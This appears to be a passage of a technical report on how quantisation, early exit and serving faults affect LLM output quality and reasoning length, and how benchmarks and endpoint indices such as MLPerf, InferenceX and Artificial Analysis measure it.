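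A system tuned to a proxy can therefore fail badly. Kaplan's *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) tested early exit on three models that each answered 60 arithmetic problems correctly when run in full. The paper measured fidelity by how often the early token was among the full model's most likely choices, and arithmetic appeared to be the safest kind of traffic by this measure. In the configuration with the highest fidelity, the models got only 10 to 28 of the 60 problems right.

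Perplexity computed on text the model has generated can even improve when a reply fails. One early-exit reply degenerated into a loop, and its perplexity was 1.151, better than the reference reply's 1.239, because repeated text is easy to predict. The usual test on a fixed text such as WikiText-2 doesn't have this flaw, but it can't detect looping either, because the model doesn't write anything. In the 3-bit Llama model, 23% of replies were repetitive, compared with 7% for the original.

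### How reliable is the judge?

Claude Sonnet 5 was a consistent judge. When it rated the same Qwen reply twice, the two scores matched 86% of the time and never differed by more than one point. Its noise had a standard deviation of 0.26 points, while the difference in score between two fresh replies from the unmodified model had a standard deviation of 0.94. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from sampling the replies, and the judge's noise accounted for only 8% of the variance in a comparison on Qwen and 12% on Llama. Adding prompts would narrow the intervals, but a more consistent judge would barely help. Kaplan's 220 prompts gave an overall interval of about ±0.11 points, and narrowing it to ±0.05 would take about 1,100.

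Other judges can be much less stable. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two older and cheaper models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to pick the better of two replies, 50 times per comparison. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that question, and the two judges agreed on only 76% of questions. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the first reply on 21 of 29 questions. The replies were deliberately close in quality, which makes this a hard test, but quantised and original replies are often close too. Rating each reply separately, as Kaplan did, at least avoids bias towards the first.

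A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that each judge gave repeatable scores that were biased in its own direction, so repeating the rating only made a biased answer look more precise. A constant bias cancels when the same judge rates both models. For example, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both ranked the optimised versions of Qwen in the same order as Sonnet 5 did, although Opus 5 scored Qwen's replies 0.36 points lower on average than Sonnet 5 did. But a bias against longer replies wouldn't cancel if quantisation made the model write more.

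Passing a zero-effect control isn't enough either, because a judge that gave every reply a 7 would pass. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) therefore tests judges separately for false differences and for usefulness. In one of its studies, the judging passed every test with cloned replies but failed both strict tests of usefulness. Kaplan's known losses provide some evidence about usefulness.

Executed checks provide more. On Qwen's hard problems, where a program checked the answers, Sonnet 5 gave an average of 6.07 to correct replies and 2.45 to wrong ones, and gave no wrong reply a 6 or 7. The program's own counts broadly agree with the ratings:

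| Qwen2.5-7B version | Maths problems solved (of 27) | Programs passing all tests (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, two samples | 19 and 15 | 8 and 7 |
| 4-bit weights | 18 | 6 |
| 3-bit weights | 12 | 2 |
| Early exit, recomputed cache | 6 | 0 |

The two reference samples differ by four maths problems, which shows how little a single run on 27 questions can establish.

Explanations have no such check, and the judge may miss errors in them. Gemini found a factual mistake in one English explanation that Sonnet 5 had rated 7. Kaplan's prompts cover familiar subjects, such as why the seasons change, so they hardly test the rare facts that Sathyanarayanan and Xu found quantised models lose. A judge could detect errors in those facts only if it had learned them itself.

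Sonnet 5 also gave the reference Qwen model the top rating of 7 on 68% of prompts and on every arithmetic problem, so an optimised version couldn't score higher there. This ceiling hides improvements and perhaps small losses, but plain mistakes still lower the rating. Early exit without recomputation got 8 of 40 arithmetic problems wrong, and its rating fell by 1.24 points, which contradicts Kaplan's conclusion that the judge can't measure arithmetic at all. Harder problems would make the test more informative.

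### What Kaplan's study leaves open

Kaplan couldn't explain the result of one control. Strict speculative decoding should score zero, but on Llama it scored −0.14 (interval −0.27 to −0.01), which is within the 0.3-point margin but significantly below zero. The loss was concentrated in hard problems, where replies averaged 1,185 tokens instead of 874. The 4-bit drafter showed no such loss when it answered alone.

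Kaplan used the unmodified Llama as its own drafter to look for a fault in the code. The score on hard problems was −0.16, but its interval ran from −0.56 to 0.24, so the test neither confirmed nor ruled out a fault. Rounding, a programming error and chance all remain possible explanations. The result doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, but it is a reason to be cautious about effects of about 0.1 to 0.2 points on Llama.

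Both models are small by current standards, so the losses may be smaller in larger ones. The 3-bit results apply only to HQQ, and GPTQ or AWQ might do less damage. The evidence that proxies misrank domains is also thin because it covers only five, although it is consistent with the results for individual replies. The design should transfer better than the numbers, because an operator can repeat it with other models, prompts and optimisations.

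### Choosing a measure

It makes sense to discard damaged versions with the cheap measures first, then run task tests and judging only on the few that remain.

| Purpose | Suitable measure | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that new software computes the same function | KL divergence or token agreement on identical text | Rounding causes small differences even in correct code |
| Rejecting badly damaged versions | Perplexity or KL divergence | A safe threshold for one model may not suit another |
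| Dividing bits between layers | KL divergence or expected acceptance rate | The sample text should resemble the operator's traffic |
| Predicting how many drafted tokens a server will accept | Expected acceptance rate | A high rate doesn't guarantee correct answers |
| Choosing between versions close to the reference model | Scores on the operator's own tasks | Small tests can't separate similar models |
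| Testing maths, code and tool calls | A program that checks the result | The program may misread a correct answer |
| Testing explanations and other open-ended writing | A calibrated judge, with people checking a sample | The judge may not notice errors about obscure facts |

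## Can a model that is faster per token take longer to finish?

Yes, if it writes enough extra tokens. This happens mostly with reasoning models, and mostly when they are quantised to 3 bits or fewer. Good 4-bit methods usually lengthen the reasoning by less than 15%, and often by only a few per cent, but some 3-bit versions of small models write several times as much as the original.

### The break-even rule

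Decoding takes roughly the number of output tokens multiplied by the time per output token. If an optimised model is $s$ times faster per token and writes $r$ times as many tokens, then

$$\frac{\text{new decoding time}}{\text{old decoding time}} = \frac{r}{s}$$

so decoding gets faster only when $s$ exceeds $r$. With $s = 1.3$, a model that writes 10% more tokens finishes in 85% of the time, and one that writes 40% more takes 8% longer. The increase, $r - 1$, is the token inflation. Benchmarks that fix the reply length set $r$ to 1, so they can't detect it.

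Longer replies also reduce $s$, because quantising the weights doesn't shrink the KV cache. In the earlier example of a 7-billion-weight model with 32 users at 2,000 tokens each, storing the weights in 4 bits cuts the data the chip reads per step from 48 GB to 37 GB, so the speed-up is at most about 1.3. With 4,000 tokens per user, the limit falls to 1.15.

On ordinary prompts, the speed-up per token usually outweighs the time spent on extra tokens. In Kaplan's experiment, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B wrote 3% more tokens than the reference model but finished the average reply in 3.4 seconds instead of 4.9. The 3-bit version wrote 5% more and took 35 seconds, because the library that ran it had no optimised kernel. An operator should therefore measure $s$ on the software that will serve the model.

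### How much longer quantised models write

The most direct measurements come from Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, published in June. They quantised the weights of two Qwen3 reasoning models and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus to 4 and 3 bits. The methods were round-to-nearest, GPTQ, AWQ, HQQ and, on the smallest model, ParoQuant, which rotates pairs of channels to even out their sizes. Six reasoning benchmarks covered maths, science, code and the mixed puzzles of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). For each benchmark, they calculated

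$$\text{token inflation ratio} = \frac{\text{average reasoning tokens, quantised} - \text{average, 16-bit}}{\text{average, 16-bit}} \times 100\%$$

and then averaged the six ratios. The table gives these averages for the Qwen3 models, the only ones with published token counts.

| Method | 4B model, 4-bit | 4B model, 3-bit | 30B model, 4-bit | 30B model, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | +43% | not tested | +43% | not tested |
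| AWQ | +8% | +276% | +14% | +33% |
| GPTQ | +12% | +49% | +4% | +19% |
| HQQ | +6% | +292% | +4% | +60% |
| ParoQuant | +5% | +25% | not tested | not tested |

The two largest figures come from models that were already badly damaged. With 3-bit AWQ, the 4B model's reasoning on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, grew from 4,692 tokens to 49,609, while its accuracy fell from 92% to 41%. That one benchmark accounts for more than half of the 276% average. An accuracy test alone would have been enough to rule out this model.

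The 30B model with 4-bit round-to-nearest is a better warning because an accuracy test would not reveal the problem. Its average accuracy on the reasoning benchmarks was 75.6%, compared with 74.8% at 16 bits, but it wrote 43% more reasoning tokens, enough to cancel a 1.4-times per-token speed-up.

Lian and colleagues also timed a full run of BBH on the 4B model. It took 285 seconds at 16 bits and 292 at 4 bits, even though the 4-bit kernel produced 1.2 to 1.4 times as many tokens per second in a separate test. The GPTQ version wrote 28% more tokens on BBH. If that was the version they timed, it generated about 1.25 times as many tokens per second as the 16-bit model, within the range measured for the kernel. The 4-bit model clearly wasn't 20% faster over the full run, though a 7-second difference in one run is too small to show that it was slower.

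In tool use, the extra tokens came mostly from longer reasoning around each call. On the multi-turn tasks of BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, the 4B model with 4-bit GPTQ generated 13% more reasoning tokens and made 4% more calls, while its score fell from 52.1% to 50.9%. The 30B model generated 3% more reasoning tokens at 4 bits and 24% more at 3 bits, with almost the same number of calls. The 3-bit 4B model's score fell to 31%, but it generated hardly more tokens than the 4-bit version, possibly because a limit of 4,096 reasoning tokens per step cut its longest reasoning short.

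Compressing the cache can lengthen reasoning too. In *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an eviction method that kept about a quarter of the cache. With this method, a 7B Qwen model wrote 39% more tokens on MATH-500 and an 8B Llama model wrote 79% more. *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) also found that small cache budgets can produce longer reasoning. Some newer models replace part of the growing cache with a fixed-size memory. In *STEPQuant* (2026), storing that memory in uniform 4-bit numbers made a Kimi model write an average of 63,400 tokens per AIME problem, close to the limit of 65,536, and the model got almost none of the problems right.

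### The effect on a busy server

Lian and colleagues isolated the effect of length by controlling how much the 30B model reasoned. They used one H100 chip, 1,000-token prompts and a batch size of 64. Making the reasoning 10% longer raised the 90th-percentile time to first token from 1,050 to 1,400 seconds and cut throughput from 0.055 to 0.047 requests per second.

Their "first token" is the first one the user sees. Many services hide the reasoning, so the user sees nothing until the model has finished it. Time to first token is usually measured to the first token of any kind, including hidden reasoning, so it would miss this delay.

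The wait grew by 33% with 10% more tokens, probably because each request stayed in the batch longer and had a larger cache for the chip to reread at every step. But the test varied only the length, so it leaves out the per-token speed-up that would offset some of the delay.

### Why the reasoning gets longer

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, a June 2026 paper by four researchers at Meta, links the extra length to particular words. They gave the 16-bit and 3-bit AWQ versions of a 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model the same text and measured the KL divergence between their next-token distributions. The divergence was largest at words that express hesitation or open a new line of reasoning, such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", and smallest at mathematical symbols, digits and formatting.

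The same near-tie effect that changes other tokens explains this. After completing a step, the model could reasonably conclude, check its work or try another method, so a small error can change which it does. Divergence was strongly correlated with the 16-bit model's uncertainty (rank correlation 0.92), and hesitation words were 2 to 4 times as likely to be among the top 20 candidates at uncertain positions.

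The model may therefore reach the right answer without giving it as its final answer. When asked for the largest eight-digit binary number, the 3-bit model worked out 255, then started considering other meanings of "eight-digit" and never finished. Errors of this kind made up 19 of the model's 72 errors on MATH-500 at 16 bits, and 139 of 265 with 3-bit AWQ. GPT-5 classified the errors, using a prompt that the researchers had tuned until the classifications matched human labels more than 95% of the time.

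To test the explanation, the Meta researchers subtracted a fixed penalty $\lambda$ from the scores of 50 hesitation and branching words at every step. At a temperature of 1, a penalty of 1 lowers a 30% probability to about 14%. Across six quantised versions of the 1.5B model, this shortened the reasoning by an average of 12 to 23%, depending on $\lambda$, and accuracy held steady or rose slightly. Penalising 50 random words had almost no effect, while penalising the words with the lowest divergence lengthened the reasoning by up to 41%. Raising the scores of the hesitation words lengthened it by up to 445%.

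These controls are good evidence that hesitation words affect length, but weaker evidence that they explain all of the inflation, because the penalty also shortened the 16-bit models' reasoning by 6 to 10%. Without the penalty, the 1.5B model with 3-bit GPTQ wrote 34% more than the 16-bit model, and it still wrote 17% more when both had the penalty.

The pattern may not hold for larger models. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) tested Qwen3-30B-A3B on 40 hard maths problems and found more hesitation in the 2-bit version's output. But the share of wrong answers in which the model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it fell from 69% (of 13) at 16 bits to 45% (of 20) at 2 bits. With so few wrong answers, the fall could be chance, but there is no sign of the increase seen in the 1.5B model.

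Near 2 bits, another fault seems to matter more. Reasoning models produce a special marker when they stop reasoning and start to answer. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *RTAQ* that heavily quantised models often never produce it. They studied mixture-of-experts models and traced stopping to about 2% of the experts. Keeping those experts at 3 bits, within the same total budget, shortened the average reply on a programming benchmark from 43,100 tokens to 37,500. On science questions, where about 95% of replies already finished, the same change made replies slightly longer.

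### How strong is the evidence?

Lian and colleagues used 100 questions per benchmark, or 30 for AIME, with one greedy run per question. This is enough to establish a several-fold increase in output length, but not a 5% increase. If the change in length has a standard deviation of 50% across questions, the standard error on a 100-question benchmark is 5 percentage points. The results look noisy. With 4-bit AWQ, the 4B model's output was 7% shorter on science questions and 36% longer on MBPP.

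They also found more inflation on questions that the 16-bit model had answered correctly, and suggest that a quantised model needs extra reasoning to preserve a correct answer. Regression to the mean could explain part of this. Correct answers tend to come from runs that happened to be short, so a second run on the same questions would probably be longer even without quantisation.

The Meta researchers also found the inflation when they sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so it isn't just a product of greedy decoding. The table shows the change in average reasoning length across their five benchmarks.

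| Model | GPTQ, 4-bit | AWQ, 4-bit | GPTQ, 3-bit | AWQ, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | +10% | +16% | +34% | +149% |
| Qwen 7B | +7% | +4% | +22% | +23% |
| Llama 8B | −1% | +4% | +33% | +5% |
| Qwen 14B | −4% | −2% | −3% | +14% |
| QwQ-32B | +2% | +5% | +3% | +6% |

Liu and colleagues (2025) also found longer outputs with 3-bit weights, or with weights, activations and cache all at 4 bits, especially from the 1.5B model. Their abstract seems to contradict this by stating that quantised models "do not exhibit increased output lengths", but the paper limits that finding to mild settings, such as 4-bit weights or 8-bit weights, activations and cache. The studies therefore agree about 3 bits, and at 4 bits they differ by amounts that could be noise. Liu and colleagues estimated latency by multiplying token counts by published times per token, and found that 4-bit models gave the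 best trade-off between accuracy and latency.

A method's name does not reliably predict its inflation. With 3-bit GPTQ, the same 1.5B model averaged 6,800 tokens on MATH-500 in the Meta study and 24,300 in *RATIO* (Bao, Yan and colleagues, 2026). Differences in calibration and length limits may explain the gap. An operator should measure $r$ on the quantised files it will deploy, using the same questions and length limit for both models. It should also record how many replies hit the limit, because cut-off replies make the inflation look smaller than it is.

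### Ways to shorten the reasoning

Lian and colleagues compared several remedies on the 4B model quantised with GPTQ. The last two rows give averages over the six reasoning benchmarks. The 16-bit model scored 73% on these benchmarks with 8,500 tokens.

| Remedy | Accuracy | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt not to think (4-bit, MBPP) | 90% → 90% | 5,380 → 4,496 |
| Prompt not to restate steps (4-bit, MBPP) | 90% → 81% | 5,380 → 3,767 |
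| Prompt to use few tokens (3-bit, MBPP) | 88% → 77% | 9,704 → 6,710 |
| Calibrate on maths reasoning instead of Wikipedia text (3-bit) | 28% → 65% | 30,000 → 12,000 |
| Quantisation-aware training instead of the best calibration (3-bit) | 65% → 68% | 12,000 → 9,500 |

Prompts are easy to try, but their effect is unpredictable. At 3 bits, all three prompts lowered accuracy by 5 to 11 points. A general repetition penalty, which lowers the score of every token that has already appeared, also shortened the reasoning but often reduced accuracy, which is unsurprising in maths, where a solution has to repeat the same numbers and symbols. Changing the temperature doesn't seem to help either. *TempQuant* (2026) examined 14 points where a 3-bit model strongly preferred "Wait", and learned temperature settings barely changed the number of hesitation words that followed.

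Penalising only hesitation words is safer, though less effective than the Meta results suggest. Bao and colleagues retested the 50-word penalty on ten 3-bit models. Reasoning length changed by between −32% and +4%, and accuracy by between −1.4 and +6.9 points. Their own version, which picks the words and penalties for each model, shortened reasoning by 4 to 51%. They chose the words partly by examining replies to AIME and GPQA questions, two of the benchmarks they then tested on, so the gains may be smaller on new tasks. Even after the 51% cut, the 1.5B model wrote 18,500 tokens on average, compared with 10,100 at 16 bits.

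Calibration on reasoning traces is the best first step for GPTQ, because it needs no retraining and it improved accuracy and shortened outputs. Lian and colleagues used traces generated by the 16-bit model in all their main experiments. Their inflation figures therefore already include the benefit of this calibration, and a 3-bit GPTQ model calibrated on ordinary web text could do much worse. AWQ gains less from this calibration. When Liu and colleagues changed the calibration data from Wikipedia text to maths reasoning, the average accuracy of the 3-bit 1.5B model rose by 9.8 points with GPTQ and 1.8 with AWQ.

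Quantisation-aware training came closest to the 16-bit model, with about 12% more tokens, but it requires a training run, and the result depends heavily on the training method. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?*, compared two methods on a 3-bit Qwen3-4B. Training it to match the 16-bit model's probabilities gave an average maths score of 73.6%, compared with 61.5% for ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions. The original model scored 82.9%. On a 1.5B model, adding reinforcement learning afterwards raised accuracy slightly and shortened the replies. Reinforcement learning alone failed because the quantised model almost never produced a correct answer to reward.

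## Who checks the quality of served models today, and what do they find?

Two large speed benchmarks, MLPerf Inference and InferenceX, now run accuracy tests alongside their timings. Their accuracy tests can expose a broken server but could miss an accuracy loss of a few points. Two companies, Artificial Analysis and OpenRouter, compare endpoints, which are different providers' hosted services for the same model. Their comparisons suggest that most endpoints score about as well as the reference model. Most of the rest have faults in their settings or software that have little to do with numerical precision.

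### Minimum scores in MLPerf Inference

Hardware makers submit results from their own systems to MLPerf Inference, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The current round, v6.1, came out in September 2026. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's software changes have raised its performance by up to 1.6 times since v6.0. Such a gain could come from better kernels or from less precise arithmetic, which is why MLPerf accepts a timing only if the system also reaches a minimum quality score.

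For Llama 3.1 405B, MLCommons set the minimum score at 99% of the 16-bit reference score in the closed division, where everyone has to run the same model. If the reference scores 80%, a submission needs 79.2%. Vendors have a strong incentive to use that allowance. In NVIDIA's published results for DLRMv2, a recommendation model, each chip handled 87,228 samples per second with a 99% target and 48,666 with a 99.9% target, presumably because the looser target allows lower numerical precision.

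For GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that joined the benchmark in v6.0 and remains in v6.1, MLCommons (2026) gave the v6.0 minimums as scores:

| Test | Attempts per question | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 8 | 82.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5 | 74.95% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 3 | 84.68% |

These are good tests because competition maths and code are among the first tasks to suffer from quantisation. But a minimum score isn't an equivalence test, and a slightly damaged system can pass by chance. GPQA Diamond allows five attempts at each question, or 990 in total. If the variance between attempts at the same question averages 0.1, the standard error is 1 point, and a system whose true score is 1 point below the minimum still passes about one time in six. On AIME, with 240 attempts, the same variance gives a standard error of 2 points.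 None of the three tests covers long documents, tool calls or languages other than English.

MLCommons times GPT-OSS on a different task from the accuracy tests, summarising medical articles at low reasoning effort. A submitter could therefore pass the accuracy tests with one configuration and run the speed test with another. Two compliance checks make this harder. TEST07 runs the GPQA questions in the timed configuration, and TEST09 requires the average length of the timed replies to be within 10% of the reference implementation's.

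TEST09 is one of the few safeguards against token inflation in any speed benchmark, but it applies only to the summaries, which average 1,250 tokens and need little reasoning. A quantised model that writes 40% more on hard maths might still write summaries of normal length.

The v6.0 round also introduced MLPerf's first rules for speculative decoding, for a low-latency DeepSeek-R1 test. Submitters must use DeepSeek's own drafting module without quantising or retraining it, may not manipulate acceptance rates, and must meet the same accuracy requirement as without drafting. With exact verification, a worse drafter would only make the server slower, so the ban on changing the module is meant to keep hardware comparisons fair. The ban on manipulating acceptance rates protects quality if MLCommons applies it to relaxed acceptance rules.

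MLPerf Inference tests systems that vendors have tuned for the benchmark, so a provider using the same chips may give customers something different. A newer benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, addresses this. StorageReview says it aims to measure deployed services with real API traffic. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) announced NVIDIA's first results in November. The headline figure, a more than tenfold generational gain in throughput per watt, again measures efficiency.

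### What accompanies an InferenceX run

SemiAnalysis reruns InferenceX continually as serving software changes, so its accuracy check has to use little compute. In February 2026, the only test was GSM8K. In *InferenceX v2*, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) acknowledged that GSM8K is very easy and that developers often calibrate low-precision models on popular maths sets, which can make scores suggest better quality than users experience. They planned to add harder tests, including GPQA and SWE-bench Verified. The GSM8K check had already exposed faults in one way of dividing GPT-OSS's attention work between chips.

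InferenceX checks quality only for configurations with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, according to *AGENT.md*, a guide to the project's code. The software groups runs by model, chip, serving program, precision, input and output length, speculative decoding and attention layout. It then tests each group at the highest number of simultaneous requests and at a number near the middle. The default test is GSM8K, though the code also contains a GPQA Diamond task.

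Testing at the highest load is sensible because some faults appear only in large batches, but it would miss a fault that affects only small batches or only the 1,000-in configurations. GSM8K's questions are also short, even when the server is set up for longer prompts, so they would not have revealed the FP8 cache fault on Hopper chips, which damaged retrieval from very long texts.

GSM8K also shows little of the damage that low precision does to harder maths. A good GSM8K score is therefore evidence that the server isn't producing garbage, but only weak evidence that it handles difficult work well.

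### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, buys access to endpoints as a customer would and compares them with its own copy of the model. It launched the comparison in August with three models (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In November, *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) extended it to six models and 103 endpoints, measured between 8 October and 4 November.

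The index combines three tests:

- **BFCL-500:** 500 tool-calling tasks, with three runs of each.
- **HLE-250:** 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, with ten runs of each.
- **AA-LCR-25:** 25 questions about long documents, each with about 100,000 tokens of input, with 25 runs of each.

The reference is the developer's official weights at the recommended precision, running in vLLM or SGLang with published settings. The index is the average of the three scores as percentages of the reference's:

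$$\text{index} = \frac{100}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} \frac{\text{endpoint's score on test } k}{\text{reference's score on test } k}$$

Averaging makes a fault in one area look smaller. One endpoint for Muse Spark Open scored 49.9% on tool calling, which is 84% of the reference score of 59.1%. If it had matched the reference on the other two tests, its index would have been 94.8. A developer building an agent should look at the tool-calling score first.

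Of the 103 endpoints, 24 counted as below the reference because each one's whole 95% confidence interval was under 100.

| Model | Reference precision | Endpoints | Below reference | Range of index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4-bit experts, 8-bit elsewhere | 22 | 0 | 97.5 to 101.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8-bit | 26 | 10 | 67.2 to 99.3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 8-bit | 22 | 5 | 78.6 to 104.2 |
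| gpt-oss-120b | 4-bit experts, 16-bit elsewhere | 16 | 5 | 78.2 to 104.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 4-bit experts, 16-bit elsewhere | 12 | 2 | 91.0 to 101.5 |
| Muse Spark Open | 16-bit | 5 | 2 | 93.4 to 99.9 |

### How far to trust the intervals

If all 103 endpoints were sound, a two-sided 95% interval would still put about 2.5% of them, or two or three, below the reference by chance. The 24 endpoints that fell below it are far too many for chance to explain, and most of the lowest scores have known causes. An endpoint that fell only just below the reference and has no known cause could still be a false alarm.

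False alarms can also come in groups, because all the endpoints for a model share one reference, and if it scores too high by chance, they all look worse. GLM-5.3 may be an example. The best of its 26 endpoints scored 99.3, so all 16 that count as in line with the reference were below 100. If those 16 truly matched the reference, and its own score were exactly right, the chance of them all falling below 100 would be about 1 in 65,000. Either the reference scored too high by chance or nearly every provider loses a little quality on this model. Running the reference again would help to settle which.

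An interval that includes 100 doesn't prove that an endpoint is equivalent to the reference. For the endpoints that Artificial Analysis scored under both versions of the index, the average interval was ±4.3 points. An endpoint with an index of 96 and that interval would count as in line, though it could have kept anywhere from 91.7% to 100.3% of the reference's accuracy. With intervals this wide, no endpoint could pass an equivalence test with a 2-point margin.

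Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* explains that the intervals reflect variation between repeated runs, not how much a score might change with different questions. Version 1.1 raised the number of runs of the long-document test from 10 to 25, which narrowed its average interval from ±4.7 to ±2.6 points. The test still has only 25 questions. Version 1.1 also corrected the answer keys for two of them, and with so few questions, a wrong key matters more than most sampling noise.

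### Why endpoints fall below the reference

The table gives the causes for which Artificial Analysis published scores on GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3 Flash and Muse Spark Open.

| Model | What happened | Test | Endpoint | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Output cap of 16,384 tokens | HLE-250 | 7.6% | 63.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | Output cap of 32,000 tokens | HLE-250 | 24.8% | 63.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | Reasoning stuck in loops | HLE-250 | 19.6% | 63.6% |
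| GLM-5.3 Flash | Output cap of about 32,000 tokens (two endpoints) | HLE-250 | 22.3%, 28.5% | 55.4% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | About 30% fewer reasoning tokens (two endpoints) | HLE-250 | 48.4%, 48.6% | 55.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | Tool arguments dropped, corrupted or returned as text (three endpoints) | BFCL-500 | 50.7% to 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Muse Spark Open | Text arguments returned as numbers (two endpoints) | BFCL-500 | 49.9%, 50.7% | 59.1% |

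Output caps do the most damage because the model runs out of tokens before it answers. On the two capped GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints, about half of the HLE-250 replies reached the limit. These figures overstate the harm to most users, because Artificial Analysis runs each model in its highest reasoning mode and chose the questions partly to show differences between endpoints. Someone asking for a short email would never reach a 16,384-token cap.

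Shorter reasoning is harder to notice because the replies are complete and the endpoint received the same settings as the reference. But the model gets fewer hard questions right, and a buyer who compared only latency and the bill would prefer this endpoint. In the August results, the lowest-scoring endpoints on GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b wrote roughly half as many tokens as the reference. An operator should therefore investigate a large change in reply length in either direction.

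Tool calls can go wrong after the model has written them. The model writes a call as text, and the provider's software converts it into structured data. If that software turns a booking ID into a number, the call fails even though the model may have written it correctly. Comparing the quantised weights with the originals would not reveal this fault. The effect can be large. In August, some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22% on BFCL-500, compared with 37% for the reference.

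Some providers also stop any request that runs past a fixed time, or end the stream before the model has finished. Both cut off the longest answers, which tend to be for the hardest questions. A time limit makes quality depend on speed, since a busy server generates fewer tokens before the deadline. Someone who tested such an endpoint only at quiet hours could overestimate its accuracy.

Low precision is not among the listed causes. The GLM-5.3 Flash reference uses 8-bit weights, but all three endpoints serving the model in FP4 scored in line with it, from 97.2 to 104.2. An FP4 endpoint for Muse Spark Open was also in line with its reference, which runs at 16 bits. For three of the six models, the reference stores most of its weights in 4 bits. A provider's stated precision is therefore a poor guide to quality by itself, and an 8-bit endpoint with a low output cap can be far worse than a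 well-implemented 4-bit one. However, there were few FP4 endpoints and the intervals were wide, so FP4 could still cause a loss of several per cent. Quantisation could also explain why one endpoint scored below the reference on two tests with no visible truncation or shortened reasoning.

### What OpenRouter sees in live traffic

OpenRouter sells access to many providers through a single API, so it can see how they handle real requests. Clark (2025) explains in *Provider Variance* that the company checks whether each tool call is valid JSON (a standard format for structured data), whether the named tool exists, and whether the arguments match the tool's definition. These checks don't require reference answers. OpenRouter also records how often each provider's version of a model calls a tool when it could.

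One provider could look worse than another because they serve different customers. OpenRouter reduces this problem by giving large customers less weight, comparing providers within single applications, and checking that tool definitions are similarly complex. Clark reports that providers differed significantly more in tool calling than standard benchmarks suggested, but OpenRouter published only a sample of the data.

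The company used these measurements to create Exacto, an option that sends requests only to selected providers. A provider qualifies if its tool calls are among the most accurate, it calls tools about as often as normal, and customers don't often block it. The frequency condition is useful because a model that rarely calls a tool makes few invalid calls. But all of these checks concern form, so a well-formed request to refund the wrong order would pass them.

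Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, has published its own comparison of how often providers' versions of Kimi K2 call tools. It sent every provider the same benchmark requests, which makes differences between providers easier to interpret than in live traffic. Live traffic, however, covers situations that nobody thought to include in a benchmark, so an operator would benefit from having both.

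Clark also found that quality can improve after a launch. Six days after OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, providers' benchmark scores differed widely, but most had converged by September. Clark believes no provider has deliberately lowered quality and attributes the problems to mistakes in complicated software. OpenRouter depends on its providers, so it has some reason to judge them generously, but the causes that Artificial Analysis found mostly fit this explanation.

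OpenRouter now also publishes benchmark scores for each provider. *So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) lists the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash as of 7 September. DeepSeek's own service scored 90.2% on GPQA Diamond and 81.3% on TAU-Bench Airline, a tool-calling test. DigitalOcean scored 75.3% and 58.4% with the same model. Sail Research scored only 70.8% on GPQA but 75.2% on tool calling, which was about average, so one test can't replace the other.

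Most providers trailed DeepSeek by 5 to 7 points on tool calling. It seems unlikely that so many companies made separate mistakes of similar size, so they may share open-source software that handles this model's tool calls less well than DeepSeek's own software does. In the November index, all 22 endpoints for the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were in line with a reference copy running on vLLM. If vLLM had a weakness, the reference would have had it too. An independent copy of the model is the right baseline for finding a provider's mistakes, but it may not show the best the model can do.

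The evidence on precision from OpenRouter's providers is mixed. OpenRouter's own November 2026 test, in *LLM Quantization: What fp8 and fp4 Do to Quality and Price*, found no difference in quality between providers serving models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. But in August, the blog collectgarbage compared the developer's 8-bit endpoint for GLM 5.2 with two third-party 4-bit endpoints in *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*. It reported that the 4-bit endpoints used 6% more tokens per problem, that some replies ran on to the token limit, and that the output distributions were measurably different. One 4-bit endpoint had the same listed price as the developer's but worked out 40% more expensive.

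DeepSeek V4 Flash, which its developer trained for 4-bit weights, was much more consistent in the same test. This fits the idea that 4-bit weights are safer when the developer trains the model for them than when a provider compresses the model afterwards. But providers also differ in software and settings, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of precision. That would require running the same model at each precision on the same server.

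### When a developer's own service degrades

Buying directly from the developer doesn't remove the risk. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that lowered the quality of Claude's replies between August and early September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's TPUs, and each needs its own software.

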